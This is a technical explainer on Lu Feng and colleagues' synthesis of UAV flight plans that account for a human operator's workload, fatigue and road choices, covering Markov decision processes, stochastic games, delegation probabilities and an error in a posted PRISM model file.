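# Lu Feng's synthesis of human-in-the-loop control protocols for autonomous systems

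## Why flight plans needed a model of the operator: the position before 2015

Synthesis of human-in-the-loop control protocols is a technique from control engineering and computer science for computing how an autonomous system should act when it shares work with a person. A control protocol is a rule that specifies what the system should do in each situation. In synthesis, a computer derives this rule from a model of the system and a formal statement of what the system must achieve. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, applied the technique to an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV) that monitors a network of roads. In this case, the protocol is the UAV's flight plan. The same four authors published a journal version, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems*, in 2016.

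Surveillance flights of this kind then needed at least two people, one to pilot the aircraft and one to steer its camera and interpret the pictures. Feng and colleagues ask what happens when automation takes over most of the piloting. The remaining operator runs the camera, asks for another circuit over the target if the pictures are poor, and picks the next road at some junctions. The mission's length and route therefore depend partly on the operator, and a plan that suits a rested expert may not suit a tired beginner.

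### The Global Hawk accident

In the introduction to their 2015 paper, Feng and colleagues use a Global Hawk accident to show why designers should consider the interaction between operator and automation. The Global Hawk is a large US Air Force surveillance UAV that flies preprogrammed missions from take-off to landing. By their account, the operator commanded the aircraft to taxi at 6 knots, but under the control of its mission-planning software it accelerated to 155 knots, ran off the runway and crashed. They attribute the crash to a lack of coordination between operator and automation.

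Other accounts of the accident fit the argument less well. It happened on 6 December 1999 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to *Innovative Development*, a study of the Global Hawk and DarkStar programmes, a temperature problem in the avionics bay cut the mission short, and congested air traffic forced the aircraft onto a secondary contingency plan whose taxi commands nobody had validated. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, attributes the speed to the planning software, which inserted the descent speed of 155 knots between any two consecutive waypoints whose altitudes differed by more than a set amount. Two taxi waypoints on the ground differed by that much. The crew did not know the figure was in the plan. Williams, the paper's source for the accident, does not mention 6 knots.

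A check of the plan against a simple rule, such as a maximum speed on the ground, would have caught the error, but a model of the operator's fatigue would not have. Overwork did play a part, but among the planners. *Innovative Development* describes test staff handling five or more mission plans at once. The example is better evidence for the broader point that a crew can lose track of what its automation is about to do. An earlier survey of military accidents, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), describes the Global Hawk crew's basic task in flight as monitoring the aircraft and controlling the payload. It recommends that a crew commanding an aircraft to taxi should have the aircraft's intended speed available.

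The four authors had different research backgrounds. Lu Feng had a doctorate in computer science from Oxford and was at the University of Pennsylvania by 2015. Clemens Wiltsche was in Oxford's computer science department. Both worked in probabilistic model checking, the automated analysis of systems that behave partly by chance. Laura Humphrey studied UAV missions at the Air Force Research Laboratory. Ufuk Topcu, also at Pennsylvania, worked on synthesis for autonomous systems and had co-written a review of the subject with Wongpiromsarn and Murray, *Synthesis of Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (2013).

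### Models, strategies and requirements

The method starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which one decision-maker chooses actions whose outcomes are random. An MDP has a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and each action available in it.

In a small invented example with three states, a UAV must fly from waypoint w1 to waypoint w2, either by a short road or by a longer one through road point r. Trying the short road takes 60 time units. The UAV reaches w2 with probability 0.75, and cloud forces it back to w1 with probability 0.25. The long road always takes it to r in 60 units and then to w2 in 60 more.

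A strategy is the mathematical form of a control protocol. It assigns to every finite history of the model a probability distribution over the actions available at that point, so it may use memory and choose at random. "Always take the short road" and "try the short road twice, then take the long one" are both strategies. Once a strategy fixes every choice, only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. Under "always short", the chain moves from w1 to w2 with probability 0.75 and stays at w1 with probability 0.25. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, one failure followed by a success has probability 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

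To compare strategies, the modeller attaches a cost to each action, adds up the costs along every path, and averages over the paths according to their probabilities. The result is the expected total cost. For "always short", call the expected time x. The first attempt costs 60 units, and in a quarter of cases the UAV is back where it began, so

x = 60 + 0.25x, which gives x = 80.

The long road always takes 120 units. Trying the short road twice and then taking the long one takes 60 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.0625 × 120 = 82.5 units on average. "Always short" is therefore the best strategy, but only because the short road succeeds so often. At a success rate of 0.5 the two roads tie at 120 units, and at 0.4 the short road averages 150, so the long road is better. The same arithmetic applies if the cloud is replaced by a person who obtains a usable picture with some probability and otherwise sends the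 aircraft round again. The best flight plan then depends on how likely that person is to obtain a usable picture.

Costs alone do not define a mission. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements over time, with operators such as ◇ ("eventually"), □ ("always") and U ("until"). The requirement to visit three waypoints in any order reads

◇w1 ∧ ◇w2 ∧ ◇w6,

where ∧ means "and". Nesting the operators, as in ◇(w1 ∧ ◇(w2 ∧ ◇w6)), demands a visit to w1, later one to w2 and later still one to w6. In the three-state case the requirement is simply ◇w2. "Always short" meets it with probability 1, although no fixed deadline is certain, because an endless run of failures has probability zero.

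In verification, an engineer supplies the model, the strategy and the requirement, and a program checks whether the requirement holds. Here it would find that "always long" does not reach w2 in an expected 100 units or less. In synthesis, the engineer supplies only the model and the requirement, and the program looks for a strategy whose Markov chain satisfies the requirement, or for the strategy with the lowest cost. In the same example, it would return "always short" and the value 80.

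PRISM, a probabilistic model checker by Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman and David Parker, does both for MDPs. A common way to find the optimum is value iteration, which starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the cost of the best action under the current guesses. From a starting guess of zero, the value at w1 rises to 60, then 75, then 78.75, and approaches 80. This three-state example doesn't need software, but Feng and colleagues report that PRISM can handle MDPs with up to 10¹⁰ states.

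PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, a case study on the tool's website, gives the code for the road-network example. The user describes the operator and the UAV as separate modules, each a list of commands with a condition and the probabilities of what follows, and PRISM combines them into one model. The query for the fastest mission is a single line:

R{"time"}min=? [ F w1&w2&w6 ]

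This line specifies the minimum expected time until the aircraft has visited all three waypoints. F is PRISM's symbol for "eventually". Here w1, w2 and w6 are flags that become true when the aircraft first visits the corresponding waypoint and stay true. If they represented its current position, the aircraft would have to be at all three waypoints at the same time to meet the condition.

### Formal planning with people in 2014

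The road network came from Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu (2014), in *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. They were concerned that a single operator now had to plan missions for several UAVs and could hardly foresee how the tasks would interact. They proposed that the operator state the mission in temporal logic and let a program generate the routes. They drew up a table of reusable patterns, such as coverage, sequencing and avoidance, and a map with waypoints, eight angles of approach around each, and restricted operating zones (ROZs), which the aircraft should keep out of.

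They obtained plans from an ordinary model checker by using it to check the claim that the mission could never succeed. If the claim is false, the program returns a counterexample, which is a flight plan. Such a plan works but may not be short, and computing time varied enormously with the algorithm. For four UAVs on a five-by-five grid, with four constraints to keep aircraft apart, one algorithm needed 492 seconds and another 0.277. For a similar task without those constraints, the second algorithm was slower. A solver for optimal plans returned good routes but could handle only fairly short requirements. They took both speed and plan quality seriously because, in their experience, operators reject poor plans and will not put up with slow software.

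The person in this scheme writes the requirement but is not represented in the model, which contains aircraft and roads but no probabilities. Humphrey and colleagues listed uncertainty and probabilistic requirements among the open problems, along with the practical problem that UAV operators do not know temporal logic.

Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, kept the person in the system during operation. They started with cases where no fully automatic controller can guarantee the requirement. In their driving example, car A must keep car B in sight, but a third car can move in and block A's view and path within two time steps. Their solution has an automatic controller, a human driver and an advisory controller that decides when the driver should take over. The advisory controller may use only past and present information, and it must call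 on the driver sparingly, weighing the chance of a failure against the burden of human control. It must also give the driver time to respond. If the driver needs three time steps, the warning must come at least three steps before any unsafe state, and the automatic controller must keep the car safe in the meantime.

This design depends on only one trait of the driver, response time. After taking over, the driver may respond to the traffic in any way, and Li and colleagues left richer driver models to future work. That is reasonable for an emergency handover, but it does not help with an operator who works alongside the automation for a whole mission and whose pictures get worse as the hours pass.

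Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, came closest to what the UAV problem needed. They combined three probabilistic models: the system under automatic control, the same system under human control, and the operator's state of mind. Their example is a robot arm that moves objects from a table into a box. On its own, the arm succeeds with 85 per cent of small objects and 50 per cent of large ones; under human control, the rates are 95 and 75 per cent. The operator is either attentive or inattentive, the controller can ask for attention, and each step that leaves the operator attentive takes 10 units of effort instead of 5. Attention helps more when a large object is next, because human control raises the success rate more for large objects. The algorithm computes policies that balance the probability of completing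 the task against human effort, so that neither can be improved without worsening the other.

Fu and Topcu already model an operator inside an MDP, but the policy they compute selects the human's control actions as well as the machine's. A UAV operator at a junction decides for themselves which road to take, and a flight plan has to allow for whichever they pick. The model's success rates for human control also stay constant, however long the person has been working.

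### The missing operator model

In 2015, Feng and colleagues identify the gap by reviewing research on how operators perform and make decisions, and cite neither the driving paper nor the robot-arm paper. They find that little of this research suits synthesis. One line of work puts an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can supervise, and another derives rules for queueing tasks to keep the workload manageable. Both are too abstract for a flight plan because they leave out the detailed decisions an operator makes along the way.

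The existing class of human decision-making models that Feng and colleagues cite covers only tasks with two options, whereas waypoint w6 on the road map has three exits and w2 has four. Cognitive architectures, which are computer simulations of human thought, can represent much more complicated behaviour, but Feng and colleagues judged that they did not yield models in a mathematical form concise enough for synthesis. Synthesis has to work through every state the operator and the aircraft can reach together, with a probability or a free choice attached to each step.

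Their complaint is fair for the UAV problem, though the robot-arm model needed only a few mental states and some transition probabilities to include a person in an MDP. It was harder to choose states that matter to a surveillance mission, such as workload and fatigue, and to find defensible numbers for them.

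## The 2015 model of a busy and tiring operator

Feng and colleagues took their road map from Humphrey and colleagues. It has six waypoints, w1 to w6, where the UAV photographs targets, and nine road points, r1 to r9, along the roads between them. Eight angle points surround each waypoint at intervals of 45 degrees, because a target may be easier to photograph from one side than from another. The UAV model has one state for each point the UAV can occupy, which makes 6 + 6 × 8 + 9 = 63 states.

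Missions start at w1, which connects to w2 through r9 and to w6 through r1 and r2. The direct road from w2 to w6 passes through r7 and r8, and r8 lies inside an ROZ. Other ROZs cover a few angle points around w3 and w5.

Feng and colleagues call each extra circuit over a target a loiter. The checkpoints are waypoints w2, w5 and w6, where the operator picks the next road. The aircraft leaves each waypoint through one of eight equally likely angle points.

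### The operator's routine

The operator model is a Markov chain that repeats the same routine at every waypoint. First, chance sets the operator's workload to low or high, with probability 0.5 each. The operator then takes a picture, which is good with probability p_l(k) under low workload and p_h(k) under high workload. The counter k is the number of image tasks since the start of the mission. Fatigue enters through a single step:

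p_l(k) = p_l(0) if k < T, and p_l(k) = f · p_l(0) if k ≥ T,

with the same rule for p_h. In most of the experiments p_l(0) = 0.9, p_h(0) = 0.8, T = 10 and f = 0.7, so a tired operator's success rates fall to 0.63 and 0.56. The counter stops at T, which keeps the model finite. In PRISM's published code the discount starts slightly later, once k exceeds the threshold.

If the picture is bad, the aircraft loiters and the routine starts again with a newly drawn workload. The aircraft may leave once the picture is good. If the waypoint is a checkpoint, the operator picks a road with fixed probabilities. At w6, for example, the probabilities are p for r2, p′ for r3 and p″ for r8, which add up to 1.

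Feng and colleagues based the form of this routine on general findings about human performance. Their main source, Boff and Lincoln's *Engineering Data Compendium* (1988), has data on many tasks in which people make more errors under stress and fewer as they become more proficient. People who watch for rare signals without a rest also miss more of them over time. Therefore p_h never exceeds p_l, skilled operators start with higher values of both, and f is below 1 for anyone who tires. In a naval study by Makeig and colleagues (1990), response rates began to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70 to 80 per cent of their starting level, which gives a rough size for the discount.

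The baseline f = 0.7 is at the bottom of that range. However, Makeig's participants were listening for faint bursts of noise, as a sonar operator does, and their performance declined over minutes of unbroken attention. A camera operator works for short periods separated by flights, and fatigue in the model depends on the number of pictures instead of minutes. The evidence supports a decline of about this size better than it supports a sudden drop after the tenth picture.

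To show that operators differ, Feng and colleagues also cite Koelega's meta-analysis of 53 studies, in which introverts detected visual signals better than extraverts. Smulders (2008) describes the meta-analysis as only mild support for the theory behind that difference. The model does not depend on this finding, since personality is not one of its parameters.

### Joining the operator and the aircraft

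The operator and UAV models share two actions, loiter and fly, which they can take only together. The random outcomes in the two models are independent, so their probabilities multiply. If the operator picks r3 at w6 with probability 0.5 and the aircraft leaves through a particular angle point with probability 1/8, the combination has probability 1/16. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), which reuses the example to teach synthesis, explains that the shared actions represent messages over a reliable link.

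The combined model has about 60,000 states, because each state records the aircraft's position, the waypoints it has visited, the operator's condition and the value of k. Its size depends mainly on T. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021), a later paper by Chen, Kayla Boggess, Parker and Feng, used a version with 28,401 states for a threshold of 5, 56,901 for 10 and 113,901 for 20. Each extra image task before fatigue adds 5,700 states, which is a small increase for PRISM.

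The operator model has to be fully probabilistic because an MDP has only one decision-maker. If the operator's choice of road at w2 were left open, the solver would fill in whichever road suited the mission best, and the resulting flight plan would work only if the operator happened to agree. Feng and colleagues therefore give every operator choice a probability. The solver's strategy σ for the combined model then amounts to a strategy σ′ for the aircraft alone:

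(M_OP ‖ M_UAV)^σ = M_OP ‖ M_UAV^σ′

M_OP is the operator model, M_UAV is the UAV model, and ‖ joins them. On the right-hand side, only the aircraft follows a computed strategy.

Ideally, the probabilities would come from the operator's own records. Feng and colleagues suggest training logs and cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for studying how people make decisions at work. They imagine a library of habits that a planner could match to any map. An entry might record that, at a three-way crossing with a bridge, the operator takes the bridge half the time.

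### What a bad picture costs

In the experiments, a loiter takes 10 time units and each leg between neighbouring points takes 60. These durations explain much of what Feng and colleagues found.

Because chance sets the workload anew for each picture, the probability that a picture is good is simply the mean accuracy a = (p_l + p_h)/2. An operator needs 1/a pictures on average to get a good one. The first needs no extra loiter, so the expected number of extra loiters per visit is

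1/a − 1 = (1 − a)/a.

| Accuracy (low / high workload) | Mean accuracy a | Extra time per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.8, rested | 0.85 | 1.8 units |
| 0.9 / 0.8, tired (f = 0.7) | 0.595 | 6.8 units |
| 0.5 / 0.4, rested | 0.45 | 12.2 units |
| 0.2 / 0.1, rested | 0.15 | 57 units |

Fatigue adds 5 time units per visit for the baseline operator, one-twelfth of a flight leg, while very low accuracy adds nearly a whole leg. An operator at 0.2 and 0.1 also needs almost seven pictures per visit, so fatigue sets in during the second visit and raises the extra time to about 85 units. In the model, fatigue therefore adds the most time for operators who were already inaccurate.

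Feng and colleagues computed the minimum expected time for a range of operators to complete a mission covering all six waypoints. This time fell as T or f rose and was lowest at f = 1, when fatigue has no effect. It also fell as p_l(0) and p_h(0) rose. They report that a wider gap between an operator's two accuracies lengthens the mission, but this is true only if the wider gap lowers the mean of the two. An operator with accuracies of 1.0 and 0.7 would take the same time as one with 0.9 and 0.8.

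### Plans for two operators

To show that different operators need different plans, Feng and colleagues took a mission to w1, w2 and w6 and minimised fuel, at one unit per leg and nothing for loitering. Their cautious operator always avoids ROZs, choosing r5 at w2 and r2 at w6. The best plan for this person costs 8 units:

w1 → r1 → r2 → w6 → r2 → r1 → w1 → r9 → w2

If the aircraft visited w2 first, which looks shorter on the map, the cautious operator would then send it down r5 towards w5, another checkpoint. If the operator picks each of the three roads there equally often, as in PRISM's code, that order averages 11 units.

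The second operator chooses r7 at w2 and r3 at w6, perhaps for lack of training or because a high workload hides the danger. The best plan now costs 5 units and goes through the ROZ:

w1 → r9 → w2 → r7 → r8 → w6

The difference comes entirely from the choice of roads, since accuracy and fatigue have no effect on fuel here. The second plan is "optimal" only for fuel, because the requirement mentions nothing else. The aircraft could turn back at r7, before the ROZ, but the solver relies on one operator's failure to notice danger to shorten the route.

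### Trading time against risk

A requirement can cover danger as well. For the same three waypoints, Feng and colleagues asked for strategies that keep two averages within bounds at once:

E[time] ≤ v1 ∧ E[ROZ visits] ≤ v2

E stands for the expected value, and a single strategy has to meet both bounds. The best achievable pairs of bounds usually form a Pareto curve, along which neither number can fall unless the other rises. For the baseline operator, the curve runs from about 400 time units and 0.75 ROZ visits to about 1,040 time units and no visits.

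PRISM's code leaves the operator's route probabilities for the user to set. If the operator at w2 picks r7 half the time and r5, r6 and r9 a sixth of the time each, both ends of the curve follow from a short calculation.

The fastest strategy goes to w2 first. Let V be the expected time from there, once the operator has a good picture. If the operator picks r7, the aircraft flies on through r8 and reaches w6 after three legs, or 180 units. If the operator picks r9, it goes round through w1, r1 and r2, which takes about 302 units including another picture at w1. From r5 or r6 it turns back to w2, which takes about 122 units with the new picture, and the operator chooses again:

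V = 1/2 × 180 + 1/6 × 302 + 1/3 × (122 + V), which gives V ≈ 271.

Reaching w2 and taking the first two pictures adds 124 units, for a total of about 395. The expected number of ROZ visits R satisfies R = 1/2 + R/3, so R = 0.75.

The safest strategy turns back at r7 too and waits for the operator to pick r9. That takes six visits to w2 on average, so V = 302 + 5 × 122 = 912. The total is 1,036 units, and fatigue on the longer missions raises it to about 1,040. A solver that could make the operator's choices itself would pick r9 at once and report about 425 units for the same safety. The difference of roughly 600 units arises because the operator has other preferences.

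A UAV can also achieve results between these two extremes by choosing its strategy at random. If a fair coin toss before take-off decides between the fast strategy and the safe one, the expected time is (400 + 1,040)/2 = 720 units and the expected number of ROZ visits is 0.75/2 = 0.375. These are averages over many missions, each of which is either fast and risky or slow and safe.

Another strategy can be a better compromise than a coin toss. In the same model, the aircraft can avoid r8 but, when the operator picks r5, continue through r4 to w5 instead of turning back. It then enters an ROZ only if it happens to leave w5 through one angle point. This takes about 790 units with 0.19 ROZ visits. A coin weighted three to one towards the safe strategy has the same risk but takes 880 units.

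To search through all such possibilities, a solver can use linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. For each state s and action a, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the strategy takes a in s. Two kinds of constraint apply:

- The strategy leaves each state as often as it enters it, counting the start of the mission as one entry to the initial state.
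- The sum of x(s, a) × time(s, a) is at most v1, and the sum of x(s, a) × ROZ(s, a) is at most v2.

If some x satisfies all the constraints, the corresponding strategy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. If we ignore fatigue, the fast strategy continues from r7 to r8 0.75 times per mission, and the safe one turns back at r7 three times. Choosing between them with a fair coin averages these values, giving x = 0.375 for continuing and x = 1.5 for turning back. Instead of using the coin, the aircraft can therefore continue with probability 0.375/1.875 = 0.2 each time it reaches r7.

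Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, had proved that linear programming settles such questions for several temporal-logic requirements at once, in time polynomial in the size of the model. They also showed that the strategy may need both memory and randomness. PRISM draws the curve in another way. According to the manual page *Multi-objective Properties*, its linear-programming method does not support Pareto queries, so it solves a series of simpler problems by value iteration. The query is

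multi(R{"time"}min=? [ C ], R{"ROZ"}min=? [ C ])

This query is for the best trade-offs between expected total time and expected total ROZ visits. C adds up time or visits over the whole run, whereas F in the single-objective query stops counting at a target. PRISM's *Reward-based properties* defines the F value as infinite if a strategy might never reach its target, so a plan cannot get a low total by leaving the mission unfinished. With C, the model itself has to stop adding time and visits once the aircraft has been to all three waypoints.

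The temporal logic in these queries goes no further than "eventually reach these waypoints", and the queries express everything else as expected costs. None of the MDP experiments requires visiting the waypoints in a set order, and the queries count ROZ visits instead of forbidding them. The patterns of Humphrey and colleagues were more varied.

Feng and colleagues drew the curve for many operators. Changing the fatigue parameters moved it least, changing the accuracies moved it more, and changing the route probabilities moved it most, and irregularly. Fatigue has little effect because, with baseline accuracy and the route probabilities above, the fastest strategy needs about three pictures per mission and the safest about nine, so the operator seldom reaches T = 10. Route probabilities have a larger effect because each route choice can add or remove whole flight legs. If the operator picks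 r7 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, the chance of r9 falls from 1/6 to 1/15. The safe strategy then needs nine more visits to w2 on average, which adds about 1,100 time units.

### What the operator model leaves out

In the model, fatigue makes good pictures rarer, but even an exhausted operator recognises every bad one and asks for another loiter, so human error at the camera only causes delay. In the vigilance research behind the model, however, tired people miss things, and a surveillance crew would probably worry more about a missed target than about 5 extra units of time in the air.

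Fatigue also never wears off, because the counter k can only rise. Even a long flight between waypoints gives the operator no rest. Workload has the opposite problem, because the model samples it again for every picture, regardless of what has just happened. As one alternative, *Cooperative interface of a swarm of UAVs* (2008) describes how to compute four levels of workload from the operator's recent commands and alarms, with older events counting for less.

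The computed strategy can depend on anything in the combined state, including the operator's current workload, as if the aircraft could observe it. This assumption does no harm in the published code, which resets the workload before the UAV picks a road and draws the next value independently, so knowing the old value would not help. In a model where a busy spell lasted for several pictures, the aircraft would benefit from knowing the workload and would need some way to find it out. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists work on unmanned vehicles that treats the operator's state as hidden and uses it to predict the operator's next actions.

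The main objection to the experiments is that no operator took part in them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to real behaviour data and used "some fictional numbers". They reply that the numbers follow the general trends in human-factors research and that they aimed to demonstrate what the method can do. This is a sufficient defence of the method, because the solver works the same way whatever probabilities it receives.

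This defence is weaker for the findings about operators. The assumptions almost directly imply that skilled and rested people finish sooner. The small effect of fatigue depends on setting a loiter at 10 units and a leg at 60. If a loiter also took 60, fatigue would add about 30 units per visit for the baseline operator instead of 5. The literature that Feng and colleagues cite concerns accuracy, stress and fatigue, and contains no trend for which road a person will choose at a junction. The route probabilities therefore have the least evidence of any parameter, although they affect the results most.

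## When the operator may choose anything: the game model of 2015 and 2016

The MDP needs a probability for every road at every checkpoint. In the second half of their 2015 paper, Feng and colleagues do without these probabilities because they may be hard to obtain and nobody can make an operator follow them. Operators also re-task a UAV when something unforeseen happens, and their past habits are a poor guide to what they will do then.

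In the new model, the operator picks the road at a checkpoint, and the model assigns no probabilities to that choice. The operator also picks the angle point through which the UAV leaves each waypoint, which was chosen at random in the MDP. Workload, accuracy and fatigue are modelled as before. The 2016 journal version covers both models. Its abstract is almost identical to the 2015 abstract, except that Feng and colleagues add a "detailed UAV mission planning case study".

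### A game between the UAV and the operator

A stochastic two-player game is an MDP whose states are divided between two players. Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in 1953. In this model, Player 1 is the UAV, which chooses the action in the states S₁, and Player 2 is the operator, who chooses it in the states S₂. Actions still have random outcomes. The UAV follows a strategy σ₁ and the operator follows a strategy σ₂. Fixing one strategy turns the game into an MDP, and fixing both turns it into a Markov chain.

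A UAV strategy σ₁ wins the game G for a requirement φ if

G^(σ₁,σ₂) satisfies φ for every operator strategy σ₂.

The UAV must commit to σ₁ without knowing σ₂, but σ₁ can still react to the operator because it depends on everything that has happened so far. If the aim is a fast mission, the solver looks for the σ₁ that minimizes the longest expected mission time any operator strategy can cause.

Feng and colleagues consider the worst case appropriate when a designer cannot or does not want to restrict the operator. They do not assume that the operator is hostile. A time limit that holds for every possible operator also holds for a helpful one, but a flight plan built for the worst case may be slower with a typical operator than a plan built for that person.

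The game model lets the operator choose the angle because the operator may know which side gives the best picture. In the game file on PRISM's website, accuracy is the same from every angle, so in the worst case this freedom can only do harm. Because one angle point at w5 lies in an ROZ, leaving w5 adds an eighth of an ROZ visit on average in the MDP, but a whole visit in the worst case of the game.

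For a single objective, PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, uses value iteration with a different rule for each kind of state. Where the UAV chooses, the program takes the lowest value among the available actions. Where the operator chooses, it takes the highest, and where chance decides, it takes the average. The query on PRISM's website differs from the MDP query mainly in its first symbol, which names the player whose strategy the program should find:

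<<p1>> R{"time"}min=? [ Fc w1&w2&w6 ]

Because there are two objectives, the program keeps a set of pairs for each state, such as 500 time units with 0.5 ROZ visits, that the UAV can guarantee from that state. In an operator state, a pair stays in the set only if the UAV can guarantee it after every choice the operator might make. In a UAV state, the UAV only needs to guarantee the pair by choosing one action or mixing actions at random. Repeated updates give successive approximations of the Pareto curve, and the program builds a strategy from them. Wiltsche (2015) reworked the UAV game in a doctoral thesis, *Assume-Guarantee Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games*, and stopped after 100 rounds of updates because more rounds made no significant difference.

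### Why the operator has to delegate sometimes

An operator with complete freedom can prevent the mission from ever finishing. Feng and colleagues give the example of an operator who sends the UAV round w2, w6 and w5 forever. As Wiltsche specifies, this loop defeats a mission that has to visit w3. It would not defeat the mission in the game experiments, which covers only w1, w2 and w6, but other choices would:

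- If the UAV goes to w6 first, the operator can answer r3 at both w6 and w5. The UAV then never gets out to w2.
- If it goes to w2 first, the operator can answer r5 or r6 at w2, and r4 or w4 at w5. The UAV then never reaches w6.

To rule out such endless missions, Feng and colleagues introduce a delegation probability, written d here. At each checkpoint, the operator leaves the choice of road to the UAV with probability d and otherwise picks any road. This assumes less about the operator than assigning a probability to every route. They also argue that d does not depend on a particular map or mission, so a planner could estimate it by counting how often the operator delegated in training or on past flights.

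The effect of d on the mission to w1, w2 and w6 follows from a short calculation. The UAV does best to visit w2 first. If the operator then delegates, it flies through r7 and r8 to w6, which takes 180 units. If not, the worst answer is r5 or r6. The UAV turns back, reaches w2 again after 120 units, and the operator has another chance to delegate. Ignoring loiters, the expected time V from w2 satisfies

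V = 180d + (1 − d)(120 + V), which gives V = 60 + 120/d.

Reaching w2 in the first place takes 120 units, so the whole mission takes 180 + 120/d.

| Delegation probability d | Worst-case expected time, without loiters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300 |
| 0.8 | 330 |
| 0.6 | 380 |
| 0.4 | 480 |
| 0.2 | 780 |
| 0.1 | 1,380 |

Feng and colleagues plot the worst-case time for delegation probabilities from 0.4 to 1, on an axis from 300 to 500 units, and find that more delegation makes the mission faster. The lower limit of 300 is the flying time of the shortest route, which has five legs of 60 units each. Most of the delay caused by an operator reluctant to delegate falls outside the plotted range, since lowering the probability from 0.4 to 0.2 adds 300 units.

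At moderate values of d, the worst case in the game is not much slower than the fastest plan in the MDP. With d = 0.5 and baseline accuracy, the game gives about 425 units including loiters, compared with about 395 for the MDP.

In the game, a UAV can avoid r8 by taking r9 as soon as the operator delegates and then reaching w6 by way of w1. This adds two legs, or 120 units, at any value of d. That is far less than the roughly 640 units the same safety added in the MDP, where only the operator could pick r9.

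This analysis assumes that the operator decides afresh at every checkpoint. Suppose half the operators always delegate and the other half never do. A planner who pools their decisions will estimate a delegation probability of 0.5 and expect a worst case of about 425 units. But with an operator who never delegates, the mission may never end. An operator re-tasking the UAV because of an emergency is also likely to refuse to delegate several times in a row. The planner would therefore have to estimate the probability separately for each operator, and preferably for each kind of situation.

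Feng and colleagues suggest a more detailed version in which operators delegate more often when they are busy or tired. Fatigue could then shorten the worst-case mission. Raising d from 0.4 to 0.5 saves 60 units, while a tired baseline operator's poorer pictures add about 5 units per visit, with only three or four visits per mission on average.

### The figure of 3,500 time units

To show that the game gives poorer guarantees than the MDP, Feng and colleagues report an expected time of around 3,500 units when the operator never delegates. This figure conflicts with the published map. With d = 0, the operator can use the answers listed above to keep the UAV away from w2 or w6 forever, whichever it visits first, so the worst-case time should have no upper limit, as the term 120/d also implies.

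Their plot of time against ROZ visits has a label for zero delegation, but its time axis ends at 1,200 units, far below 3,500. Even at d = 0.1, the calculation above gives at least 1,380, which is also beyond the axis. The paper does not reconcile these numbers. Wiltsche draws the same kind of plot only for delegation probabilities of 0.1 and above, and does not repeat the figure of 3,500. The general claim still holds, because an unlimited worst case is certainly poorer than the MDP's result, but 3,500 is not a reliable measure of how much time an uncooperative operator adds.

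### An error in the posted game file

The game file on PRISM's website has a mistake in the line for a tired operator under high workload. Both outcomes in that line, the one with the discounted probability and the alternative, give a good picture. The corresponding line in the MDP file is correct.

In the posted game, a tired operator under high workload never takes a bad picture. For the baseline operator, mean accuracy when tired is 0.815 instead of 0.595, and the extra time per visit is 2.3 units instead of 6.8. This operator does better tired than rested if the fatigue discount f is above about 0.78.

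Feng and colleagues do not state whether their plots came from this file, so it is unknown whether the mistake affected them. However, the time axis of their delegation plot ends at 500, which fits the faulty line. In the plot's slowest case (d = 0.4, f = 0.2 and a fatigue threshold of 0), the expected time is about 500 units with the line as posted and about 610 with the line corrected, assuming accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, which Wiltsche gives for a plot with the same ranges.

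The thesis reprints the file with the same line, and one of its findings is consistent with the mistake. Wiltsche reports that changing the operator's accuracy alters the mission time by at most 10 per cent, and concludes that designers should pay more attention to when operators can delegate. The plot compares accuracies from 0.9 and 0.8 down to 0.2 and 0.1, with d = 0.5, f = 0.7 and a fatigue threshold of 2. At the fast end of the curve, the mission takes about 425 time units with the best operator and 465 with the worst when the file contains the faulty line, a difference of 9 per cent. When the line is corrected, the times are about 430 and 660, a difference of more than 50 per cent.

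The effect of delegation comes from flight legs, so it does not depend on the faulty line. Testing the claim that accuracy matters little in the game requires a new run with a corrected file.

### Admissible operating regions

A designer can also assume that the operator's choice probabilities stay within a certain range, rather than fixing them or leaving them completely free. At a checkpoint with three roads X, Y and Z, the operator picks each road with probability x, y or z, and these add up to 1. All such distributions (x, y, z) form a triangle. Each corner represents an operator who always picks the same road, and every point inside represents a mixture. The admissible operating region is the part of this triangle where the designer assumes the operator's distribution will stay.

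Allowing the whole triangle assumes nothing about how the operator chooses, while allowing only a single point reduces the game to the MDP. For a smaller triangle inside the large one, Feng and colleagues let the operator in the game choose among its three corner distributions instead of among the three roads. Checking the corners is enough for an expected time, because every other point in the triangle is a mixture of them, and a mixture's expected time is never worse than that of the worst distribution in it. A larger region makes the plan more robust to unknown or changing behaviour but worsens the guaranteed performance.

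In an invented example, the mission has already reached w2, and the operator never delegates and picks only r7, r5 or r9. The UAV needs 180 units in total to reach w6 from r7 and 300 from r9. From r5, it returns to w2 after 120. If the operator keeps to one corner throughout, the expected times without loiters are as follows.

| Probability of r7 / r5 / r9 | Expected time from w2 |
|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 240 |
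| 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 420 |
| 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.6 | 300 |

The UAV can guarantee 420 units, a limit set by the corner where the operator picks r5 most often. A better estimate of how often operators pick r9 would not improve the guarantee. If new data justified moving the r5 corner to 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3, the guarantee would fall to 320.

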